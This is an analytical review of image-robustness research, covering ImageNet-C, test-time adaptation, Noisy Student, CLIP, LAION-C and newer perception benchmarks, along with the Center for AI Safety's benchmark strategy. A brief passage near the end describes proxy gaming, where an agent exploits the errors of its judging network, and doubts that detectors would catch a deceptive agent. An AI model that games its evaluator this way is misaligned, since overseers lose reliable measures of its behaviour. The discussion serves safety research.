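Under ImageNet-C's rules, a network sees each picture in isolation and can't change during the test. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues considered this too strict for many uses. Dirt on a factory camera affects every picture in much the same way, and a car in a sandstorm takes many sandy pictures in a row. These pictures have no labels, but they contain information about how the input has changed.

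Most image networks of the time contained batch normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts the average of each internal feature and divides by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive values in a familiar range. Normally the averages come from the training pictures. Fog or noise shifts the features, and the old averages no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues therefore blended the old average with one computed from the test pictures:

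μ = (N / (N + n)) × μ_train + (n / (N + n)) × μ_test.

Here n is the number of test pictures, and N sets how many pictures the old average counts for. The method adjusts the variance the same way. Suppose a feature averages 0.50 in training and 0.80 over eight foggy pictures. With N = 16, the new average is 0.60. The method needs no labels and does not change the network's learned weights.

The table shows the mCE of four networks.

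| Network | No adaptation | 8 pictures at a time | Thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

Adaptation helped the plain ResNet-50 more than AugMix did. Adapting to even a single test picture lowered its mCE to 71.4. Full adaptation raised its accuracy on corrupted pictures from 39.2% to 50.7%, recovering nearly a third of the accuracy it had lost to the corruptions. A good part of its failure on ImageNet-C therefore came from outdated averages, which are easy to correct, rather than from features that were useless on degraded pictures.

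Schneider and colleagues also found that accuracy falls steadily as these statistics move away from their training values, so the size of the change can serve as a warning. A line fitted to one corruption could estimate a network's accuracy on that corruption to within one or two percentage points, but the estimate was off by 5 to 15 points when the line was fitted to a different corruption from the same group, such as another blur. That error is too large for most practical decisions.

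*Tent* (2020) introduced a method that continues to train the network during the test. Without labels, it can't minimise the usual error, so it minimises the entropy of the network's own predictions:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Entropy is low when one class receives nearly all the probability. Tent adjusts only a limited part of the network, a sensible precaution because a network that gave every picture the same label with full confidence would have zero entropy. Tent reached an average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for adapting the normalisation alone and 50.2% for the best robust training method at the time.

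Tent may work against detection, because minimising entropy pushes up the maximum softmax probability whether or not the answer is right.

Scores with and without adaptation don't belong in the same ranking. An adapted score measures how well a network does after it has adapted to one condition. ImageNet-C also suits adaptation unusually well, because each batch contains one corruption at one severity, applied to an even mixture of 1,000 classes. A traffic camera mostly records vehicles, so the averages of its images could change because of the objects in view rather than fog. Schneider and colleagues accept that adaptation is possible in many uses but not all, and recommend reporting adapted scores alongside the usual ones.

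Their adaptation method stopped helping when the network had trained on enough data. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone from 66.6 to 56.7. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the same design improved only from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3.

### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used a Google collection of 300 million pictures but ignored its labels. A first network, the teacher, labelled the pictures for a second one, the student:

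1. Train the teacher on ImageNet's labelled pictures.
2. Run the teacher on the extra pictures. Discard those where its top probability is 30% or less, and even out the number of pictures per class. This left 81 million different pictures.
3. Train a student at least as large as the teacher on both collections. The student's pictures are randomly altered and parts of the student are randomly switched off, but its target is the teacher's answer for the unaltered picture.
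4. Use the student as the new teacher and repeat. The best model came from three rounds.

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that the method raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 61.0% to 83.7% and lowered the mCE from 45.7 to 28.3. The starting figures come from a different network, which held the previous record. The paper's table also includes results for the student model's architecture, EfficientNet-L2, trained without the method.

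| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | mCE | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures | 85.4% | 61.0% | 45.7 | 27.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet only | 85.5% | 49.6% | 42.5 | 23.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 88.4% | 83.7% | 28.3 | 12.2 |

Compared with the same network trained without it, Noisy Student raises accuracy on ImageNet-A by 34 points, more than the summary suggests, and lowers mCE by 14 points, slightly less than the summary suggests. EfficientNet-L2 was also tested on larger corrupted images than the ResNeXt. At the ResNeXt's image size, Noisy Student had an mCE of 30.0.

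Part of the 34 points probably comes from better ordinary accuracy, because scores on ImageNet-A rise steeply once a network is more accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter it. The student's training also had some overlap with the ImageNet-C test, because its alterations came from RandAugment, whose standard operations include the brightness and contrast changes that Hendrycks and colleagues had removed from AugMix. But these are only two of the 15 corruptions, too few to explain a 14-point drop in the average.

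Noisy Student was a large advance in robustness to image corruption. Its network correctly classified 88.4% of clean images and 77.8% of the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, a drop of about 11 points, compared with about 37 for ResNet-50.

### CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. CLIP classifies a picture by matching it to the class names, so it needs no labelled ImageNet pictures.

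Feuer and colleagues measured the share of accuracy that models kept under a distribution shift. The models included three pairs with similar ImageNet accuracy but different training.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, synthetic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a large transformer | 75.5% | 94% | 68% |
| ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet | 73.3% | 42% | 47% |
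| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 59.8% | 71% | 40% |
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | 56.5% | 32% | 30% |
| CLIP-style ResNet-50, 12 million captioned pictures | 36.0% | 72% | 30% |
| ResNet trained on part of ImageNet | 36.7% | 27% | 26% |

In every pair, the model trained on captioned pictures kept far more of its accuracy under natural shifts. Both models in the third pair are ResNets, so the effect doesn't require a transformer. The advantage was smaller under synthetic shifts, where it almost disappeared in the third pair.

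The gap was especially wide on ImageNet-A, where CLIP scored 71% and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, even though ResNet-152 and the large CLIP model have about the same ordinary accuracy.

Feuer and colleagues found that every model that kept at least 90% of its accuracy under natural shifts had been trained on at least 400 million captioned pictures. Each was also large and had been trained long enough to reach high ordinary accuracy, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these features. The model trained on 12 million pictures suggests that a model can keep a high share of its accuracy without a huge collection, although its absolute accuracy was low. That result doesn't show whether the benefit came from the captions or from the wider range of pictures that came with them.

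### Networks trained only on ImageNet

Better designs do not seem to have caused most of the progress, since a newer network trained on ImageNet alone still scored poorly. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (March 2024), Du, Li and Xu tested VMamba, a design that processes the patches of a picture in sequence. The best version scored 36.8% on ImageNet-A, barely more than a transformer of similar size and less than half of Noisy Student's score from years before.

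The table compares these results with earlier ones. The years are those of the papers, and a dash means the sources used here contain no comparable score.

| Year | Network | Pictures beyond ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | ResNet-50 | None | 2% | 36% | 76.7 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 | None | 50% | – | 42.5 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 300 million, unlabelled | 84% | – | 28.3 |
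| 2020 | ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | None | – | 52% | 44.5 |
| 2020 | ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram | About a billion, tagged | – | 76% | 51.7 |
| 2021 | CLIP | 400 million, captioned | 71% | – | – |
| 2024 | VMamba, best version | None | 37% | 51% | – |

The highest scores in the table on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R all came from networks trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. Network size also matters, since EfficientNet-L2 reached 50% on ImageNet-A without extra images. On ImageNet-C, data augmentation could improve scores more than training on a billion extra images.

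Smaller networks trained only on ImageNet still failed almost completely on ImageNet-A in 2025. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested twelve ResNet-50s that had learned their features from ImageNet pictures without labels. The networks scored between 1.1% and 3.3%.

The same experiment shows that ImageNet-R is still useful for distinguishing methods that score about the same on ordinary pictures. One method, DINO, had the best accuracy on ordinary pictures, 75.1%, and another, MoCo, was close behind at 74.4%. On ImageNet-R, MoCo came first with 24.4% and DINO came seventh with 18.9%. All twelve networks had the same design and training pictures, so the difference must come from how they learned.

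### Whether the models had already seen such pictures

Unlike ImageNet, the web contains many drawings and badly damaged photographs. A model trained on web pictures may recognise a blurred bus because it has learned to cope with poor-quality images in general, or because it has seen thousands of blurred vehicles.

The controlled comparison by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that seeing renditions in training matters. In an earlier paper, *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023), the same group removed the web pictures most similar to the test images, until the rest were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's training pictures are. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures lost accuracy on some tests but still did well overall. Near-copies of the test images are therefore not the main reason for CLIP's performance, though broader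 familiarity with drawings and sketches may still be a large part of it.

The most detailed work on corruptions is *LAION-C* (2025). Li and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. They then built a new test, LAION-C, from six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. They measured each test's distance from LAION with a standard metric for comparing image collections, and got about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

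They also count LAION-C's greater difficulty as a sign that it is less familiar. This is weaker evidence, because a test can be hard for other reasons. In two of the distortions, shapes or stickers cover 62% to 93% of the object, which removes much of the information.

### People and models on LAION-C

LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 6%. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. The table shows the accuracy of the best person and the best model on each distortion, averaged over the five strengths.

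| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from tiles that are themselves small photographs | 58% | 54% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short vertical strokes | 55% | 58% |
| Glitch | Shifts parts sideways and separates the colours | 79% | 78% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 63% | 99% |
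| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, stars and squares | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers | Covers it with pieces of other photographs | 36% | 53% |

The best model overall, a large transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

The result reverses the older finding that people cope with distorted pictures far better than networks do. The comparison is limited, however, because people might have done better with more time, and because the models' largest leads are on distortions that hide most of the object or change its lighting. Li and colleagues suspect that models identify some covered objects from the bits of background still visible. If so, a model could fail when a familiar object appears in an unusual place, which is one of the things ImageNet-A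 tests.

To see whether models and people fail on the same pictures, Li and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.375. The values in the study ran from about 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same pictures. The newer models were more accurate than the old ones, but the pictures they got wrong did not match people's mistakes any more closely.

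Some of the distortions may also be less new to the models than they seem. EVA was trained partly to fill in hidden patches of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helps it with covered objects. Mintun and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between data augmentation and ImageNet-C. The evidence is mixed, though. BEiT, another transformer trained to fill in hidden patches, scored well on stickers (44%) but only near chance on geometric shapes (12%).

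More web data did not guarantee a better score. Two medium-sized transformers scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The first, trained on LAION, scored 36.4% on LAION-C. The second, trained on ImageNet-21K, a far smaller labelled collection, scored 47.1%. The models also divide pictures into patches of different sizes, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a web-trained model's good results on ImageNet-C may not carry over to stranger distortions.

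### A solved benchmark and a solved problem

A benchmark is effectively solved when good models all score about the same on it. Li and colleagues compared nine models pretrained on LAION and found that the standard deviation of their scores was about 10 points on the older test sets and about 27 on LAION-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, that test and LAION-C would rank a random pair in the same order about 83% of the time, so ImageNet-C scores still partly predict LAION-C rankings.

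Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. It still measures this for a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. For a model trained on images from the web, which may include such corruptions, it measures how well the model handles common kinds of damage, however it learned to do so. That is still useful to an engineer who needs a camera to work in fog, even if the training images included fog. But the score is no longer good evidence of how well the model would handle damage that nobody anticipated.

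LAION-C will have the same weakness if its distortions enter the training data. When Li and colleagues trained one large transformer on ImageNet pictures with the six distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%. They did this only to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them, and they ask other researchers not to train on the test's distortions.

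### What models still get wrong in 2026

The leading models of 2026 answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, so a test can ask for more than the name of the main object. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some are purely text. One picture question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

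On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The questions come in groups of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across variants and repeated tries, the same models averaged 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

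Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gives four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still the relevant one for someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every answer.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols, which suggests that the errors often arise when a model perceives the image rather than when it reasons about it.

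Like ImageNet-A, the exam was filtered using model errors. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is much milder than ImageNet-A's, but the error rates are probably still higher than they would be on easy questions chosen at random. The exam also differs from the older benchmarks in what makes it difficult. Coffee mugs and neon signs are common in photographs, so these failures need not involve an unfamiliar kind of input.

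Other tests from late 2026 contain visual questions that leading models get wrong. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of judgements that people make at a glance. One question is whether two more books would fit on a pictured library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered "no" on all three attempts. On another question, the same models mistook an aircraft's ground crew for visitors, although the open access panels indicated that they were crew. These examples were picked for display, so they show that such errors occur and can be consistent, but not how common they are.

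*HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids some of the problems of filtering. It argues that a test of human-level perception should establish, independently of how models perform, that people can answer its questions. The benchmark has 2,876 short-answer questions on skills ranging from reading text in pictures to following moving objects. Models had consistent weaknesses here too, even though the questions were designed around what people find easy.

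## 2019–2026: How far the benchmarks made robustness a research field

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in the abstract of their 2019 paper that ImageNet-C "standardizes and expands" the study of corruption robustness. A bolder claim is that ImageNet-C and Hendrycks's other benchmarks turned robustness into a research field with measurable progress.

The claim that the benchmarks made robustness a research field could mean that many researchers used them, that they led to research nobody would otherwise have done, or that this research made deployed systems safer. Citations and published scores provide strong evidence of wide use. The evidence that the benchmarks changed the direction of research is mixed, and this is harder to establish because other groups were working on similar problems. There is little evidence that deployed systems became safer. Showing that would require evidence of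 fewer failures in cars, hospitals or other places where people rely on them.

### Citations and leaderboards

Researchers cite the three main ImageNet papers heavily. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR 2019 Paper* (2026) ranks the ImageNet-C paper sixth at that conference, based on citations in research papers and patents. The same March 2026 edition ranks the ImageNet-R paper tenth for ICCV 2021, a computer-vision conference, and Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* ranks the ImageNet-A paper eleventh for CVPR 2021. The ranks don't distinguish researchers who ran the tests from those who only mentioned them.

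The ImageNet-C download page gives more direct evidence of use. On it, Hendrycks and Dietterich keep a leaderboard for ResNet-50s trained on the standard ImageNet images. Besides the baseline ResNet-50, it has nine entries, seven of them from other researchers. DeepAugment with AugMix leads with an mCE of 53.6, and Assemble-ResNet50, another group's combination of techniques, is second with 56.5. The newest entry dates from 2021, and the page last changed in August 2022. By then the best overall scores came from larger networks, which this leaderboard excludes.

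The ImageNet-P leaderboard has only two entries besides the ordinary network, and one of them is AugMix. ImageNet-C attracted more work, but both tests came from the same paper and share a download page, so the authors' prominence alone can't explain the difference.

Other researchers also set up leaderboards for corruption. *RobustBench* (2020) mainly ranks defences against adversarial examples, but it has separate lists for common corruptions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two kinds of test need separate lists because results on them can differ widely. In its CIFAR-10 figures, an ordinary network correctly classifies 94.8% of clean pictures and 73.5% of corrupted ones, but none that an attacker has altered. One entry from March 2021 raised accuracy on the corrupted pictures to 84.1%.

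ImageNet-C also became a routine test for methods with broader aims. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* reports both the mCE and the plain average error, along with results against adversarial attacks. Du and colleagues tested the VMamba design on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R in 2024, and Ozbulak and colleagues used the same two benchmarks to compare self-supervised networks in 2025. These examples show that researchers other than Hendrycks's collaborators adopted the benchmarks and that their use lasted for years, but not what share of papers on new vision models used them.

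### The name "out-of-distribution detection"

*GradPCA* (2025) counts over 15,000 publications since 2021 that mention "OOD detection" or "out-of-distribution detection". This count includes papers that mention either term only in passing and can miss papers that study the same problem under another name. *GradPCA* also describes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as one of the first widely adopted baselines.

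Salehi and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues date it to 2017, the year the MSP paper appeared at ICLR. The surveys agree but are not independent, since Yixuan Li co-wrote both and Hendrycks co-wrote Salehi's.

Hendrycks and Gimpel probably gave out-of-distribution detection its present name, but the term "out-of-distribution" was already in use. Bengio, Bastien and colleagues (2011) used it in the title of *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples*, which is about training on such examples rather than detecting them. By June 2016, safety researchers were writing about methods for detecting "out-of-distribution failures". A few months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel named one of their two problems "in- and out-of-distribution detection".

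The task of detecting unknown inputs is older than these benchmarks. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) says that it has a long history in machine learning, and places OpenMax before the MSP. Yang and colleagues treat open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem for classifiers. Novelty detection overlaps with open-set recognition too. One of their example tests for both trains a network on six of the ten handwritten digits and then tests it on all ten.

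Yang and colleagues, like Salehi and colleagues, complain that researchers study these topics in isolation, and a new name may have made the isolation worse. Some of the 15,000 publications would probably have used "open-set recognition" or "novelty detection" otherwise, so the spread of the name overstates how much new research there was.

The survey by Salehi and colleagues offers some evidence that Hendrycks's work influenced later methods. Its table of notable work lists nine OOD detection methods, starting with the MSP, and four use the MSP or a modified version as their score. But three of those four are from Hendrycks's own papers, and only ODIN came from other researchers. The better evidence is that researchers outside his circle kept using the MSP as the standard comparison, as Rozumnyi and colleagues still did in 2026.

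### What counts of safety research include

Bibliometric studies use publication records to measure research fields. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of the scientific literature from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The map groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other. Toner and Acharya searched it for keywords, read samples of the papers they found, and kept eight clusters on AI safety. Three of these were about robustness:

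| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |

The first cluster holds 72% of the papers, and the other two also include work on adversarial examples. The most cited papers in the three clusters are *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which had over 6,000 citations. The clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014 and grew rapidly from about 2017, two years before ImageNet-C appeared in its final form. Hendrycks's benchmarks therefore did not create the field of robustness to attack, which was already large and measurable.

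Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems, but their method can't test this well. Their robustness keywords included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning", but they left out "distributional shift" because so many areas of machine learning use the term. They also had no keyword for image corruption or OOD detection. A cluster qualified only if at least 5% of its papers contained keywords, so their search could easily have missed a large cluster on OOD detection.

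Later counts have a similar gap. *Still a drop in the bucket* comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which trained a model to recognise safety articles under a very broad definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract.

| Count | Literature covered | Safety papers | Share of AI or conference papers |
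|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Clusters in CSET's map, before its August 2021 update | 15,197 | Under 1% |
| ETO | Articles in English, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

ETO found that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but gives no separate figure for robustness. In the conference count, which does give one, adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, adversarial robustness accounts for 298 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 13%. The classifier put papers on truthfulness, reliability and explanation in a separate category, which it did not count as safety. Papers on blurred photographs or unfamiliar classes probably went into that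 category or into general capabilities.

None of these studies can therefore show whether ImageNet-C or the MSP made their own areas grow. But the conference count suggests that the usual meaning of "AI safety" moved away from image robustness. It included only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, while Toner and Acharya found thousands on adversarial examples alone by 2021. Toner and Acharya covered far more publications, but the two studies' definitions of safety also differ greatly.

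### Workshops and datasets from other groups

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop on uncertainty and robustness every year from 2019 to 2021. The programme for the 2019 workshop, *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, mentions robustness to "adversarial and common corruptions". The 2020 workshop listed benchmark datasets for distribution shift as a separate topic, and the 2021 workshop called for "substantial effort" on creating them.

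The workshops show that researchers had come to treat the design of such benchmarks as a research subject. Hendrycks helped organise them, so they are not independent evidence of his influence. Interest also extended beyond this series. In 2019 CVPR had its own workshop, *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Visual Learning*, which included a paper on chest X-rays with uncertain labels.

Several groups also released test sets of their own at about the same time:

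- Geirhos and colleagues presented Stylized-ImageNet, their redrawn training pictures, at the same conference as ImageNet-C.
- Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released ImageNet-Sketch in 2019, with drawings of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R later took its line drawings from this set.
- A group led from MIT released ObjectNet in 2019. It asked people to photograph household objects from odd angles and in unusual rooms.
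- A group led from Stanford released WILDS in 2020. It collected shifts that arise in practical uses, including the hospital and satellite data that Miller and colleagues tested.

Recht and colleagues also published ImageNetV2 in 2019. With so much parallel work, researchers would almost certainly have studied distribution shift without Hendrycks. They would probably have studied noise and blur too, since Dodge and Karam, Geirhos and others had already started.

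Hendrycks's benchmarks had a clearer effect on how researchers did this work. ImageNet-C let researchers compare a new method's mCE with published results, and it provided a ready-made test for those studying test-time adaptation. Others built on the benchmark by criticising it, including Mintun and colleagues with ImageNet-C-bar and Li and colleagues with LAION-C. Work of this kind depends on a shared test, though another group might have supplied one a year or two later.

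Some of the work improved benchmark scores more than it improved robustness. Patch Gaussian, for example, helped far more on ImageNet-C than on Mintun and colleagues' corruptions, which were dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. A researcher who tested only on ImageNet-C could have spent months improving a method that did little for robustness in general.

### Evidence from systems in use

Researchers applied corruption tests to driving early on. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* tested networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian, on almost 400,000 corrupted images made from one street-scene dataset and two general ones. More accurate models were usually more robust, which the paper contrasts with earlier findings for classifiers that label whole images. The journal version, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models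 with Respect to Common Corruptions* (2020), covered many more network designs and found that many performed well on realistic corruptions.

Both versions give autonomous driving as a reason for the work, but they measure how well networks label altered photographs. This is a limited measure of road safety because some errors are much more dangerous than others. A car can mislabel part of the sky without consequence, but a small error at the kerb could cause it to miss a child.

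The medical evidence has the same limit. Miller and colleagues' tests on tissue samples showed that models accurate at familiar hospitals can fail at a new one. A hospital could use such a test to reject a bad model, which would benefit patients, but the results don't show that anyone has avoided the danger.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing the same deployed system before and after its developer adopted a method from this research. Suppose a driver-assistance system missed 2% of pedestrians in fog before its maker retrained it with AugMix, and 1% afterwards. That would be weak evidence for AugMix if the maker had also changed the camera or added foggy images to the training data. RobustBench, the ImageNet-C leaderboard and the segmentation studies all report accuracy on test images, and none makes this comparison.

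Some benefits would be hard to detect even with good records. If a developer tests a model on ImageNet-C, sees it fail on foggy images and decides not to release it, the test may have prevented accidents, but no accident reports would show this. The limited evidence is therefore compatible with a real benefit but is not enough to estimate its size.

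## 2020–2026: From robustness datasets to the benchmark strategy of the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks had spent six years building and promoting benchmarks when he co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. The Center also relies on benchmarks to draw other researchers to safety problems. Some links between his early benchmarks and the Center's strategy are documented, because Hendrycks cites the image datasets in a 2021 research agenda and has described his early work in talks and interviews. Other links can only be inferred by comparing his later advice with his earlier work.

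### Robustness and monitoring in the 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided technical safety research into four problems. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events, monitoring means detecting hazards and unexpected behaviour, alignment concerns the goals a model pursues, and systemic safety uses machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks.

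The division between robustness and monitoring in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* continues one in Hendrycks's image work, between labelling an unusual picture correctly and flagging it as unusual. The paper cites ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and WILDS as existing robustness benchmarks, and cites the MSP paper under anomaly detection, one of its three monitoring topics. It presents its agenda as a revised and expanded successor to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had already paired robustness with detection in 2016.

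Hendrycks and colleagues wanted harsher tests than the existing ones. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore one printed on a shirt. Such cases are rare, but a single mistake can kill someone. They therefore recommended testing models on shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, including events that people also handle badly. They also wanted tests for agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, such as a digital assistant that books a flight to the wrong city. ImageNet-C can't measure that kind of error because it tests classifiers, which only label images.

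"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) models anomaly detection on nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where operators depend on early warnings. A detector there has to catch most hazards with few false alarms, or operators will start to ignore it. The paper adds that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag kinds of random noise absent from their training data, although noise had been among the easier tests for small images in 2016.

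The agenda also gave both lines of work a new purpose. Suppose developers train one network to judge how well an AI agent's behaviour matches human wishes, then train the agent to score highly. If the judging network makes errors, the agent can raise its score by exploiting them, much as an attacker uses adversarial examples. Researchers call this proxy gaming. A more robust judging network is harder to exploit, and an anomaly detector might flag strange behaviour by the agent.

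In his 2023 talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks said that anomaly detection had been his first safety topic, about six years earlier, and that he was still happy with the choice because it had so many uses. These included detecting proxy gaming and computer intrusions, and building "AI watchdogs" that look for malicious people or systems. Researchers had already tried anomaly detection on proxy gaming. But success with photographs, which involve no attempt to evade detection, is little evidence that a detector will catch a deceptive agent.

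### What the agenda for existential risk kept

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author published Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts for readers concerned that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the fifth post, Hendrycks explains that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* addressed academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of such risks. The post revisits many of the same areas in light of those risks and rates each from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability.

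Anomaly detection gets three for importance and two for each of the others. Hendrycks credits "many years of community building" for the number of researchers in the area, which suggests that attracting them had been a goal. The area was still small compared with adversarial robustness. The most cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000.

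Adversarial robustness, the only robustness problem the post discusses in detail, also scores three for importance but only one for neglectedness. The post has no separate entry for robustness to fog, blur or unfamiliar drawing styles, although its introduction to robustness mentions unusual and unforeseen events. Detection therefore carried over into this version of the agenda more fully than the kind of robustness that ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R measure.

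### Metrics, small problems and lasting datasets

An earlier post in the series explains the focus on benchmarks. Hendrycks and his co-author argue that machine-learning researchers make progress mainly by improving numbers. A good metric lets researchers compare very different methods and notice small gains, which add up. The two therefore see defining a metric as the first step on a new problem. They distrust metrics that need people to judge each result, because human judgement is slow, expensive and noisy.

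They also recommend working on a "microcosm", a simpler problem that resembles a larger one. A wind tunnel is simpler than a road race, but a designer can use it to make a faster bicycle. ImageNet is their main example from machine learning. Few researchers care about classifying cats for its own sake, but better ImageNet accuracy usually meant better performance on other visual tasks. Many standard components of neural networks also came out of research on image classification.

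ImageNet-C fits this description, though the connection is an inference. It uses recognising a bus in computer-generated snow, for example, as a proxy for coping with unfamiliar conditions in general. Hendrycks's results from 2020 show the limits of that proxy. AugMix and DeepAugment helped on corrupted pictures and renditions but did not close the gap on French shopfronts. The benchmark is useful only if models that do better on it also do better in unfamiliar conditions outside it.

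Another argument in the series is that datasets outlast methods, because new techniques regularly replace older ones. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that still mattered in 2022, but might have built a lasting dataset or trained researchers who stayed in the field.

Hendrycks's own record only partly supports this. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R were still in use in 2025, but two of his longest-lived contributions, MSP and GELU, are methods, both from 2016. A dataset can also stay in use while the meaning of its scores changes. This happened to ImageNet-C once developers trained models on web pictures that already included blur and snow.

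### Advice on building a benchmark

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* gives the fullest advice on designing benchmarks. Thomas Woodside, the Center's first employee, helped Hendrycks draft it in 2022. Its stated aim is to influence machine learning by defining the metrics that researchers pursue. *Devising ML Metrics* warns that a single fault, such as a high cost or an unclear score, can stop people from using a benchmark. If a new benchmark has an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, it has only a 33% chance of meeting them all.

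The post mentions ImageNet-C only in a note about Hendrycks's career, so the matches in this table are inferences.

| Advice | Earlier practice | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Report as few numbers as possible | The mCE combines 15 corruptions at five severities | Close |
| Start with low scores and remove what models already solve | ResNet-50 scored about 2% on ImageNet-A | Close |
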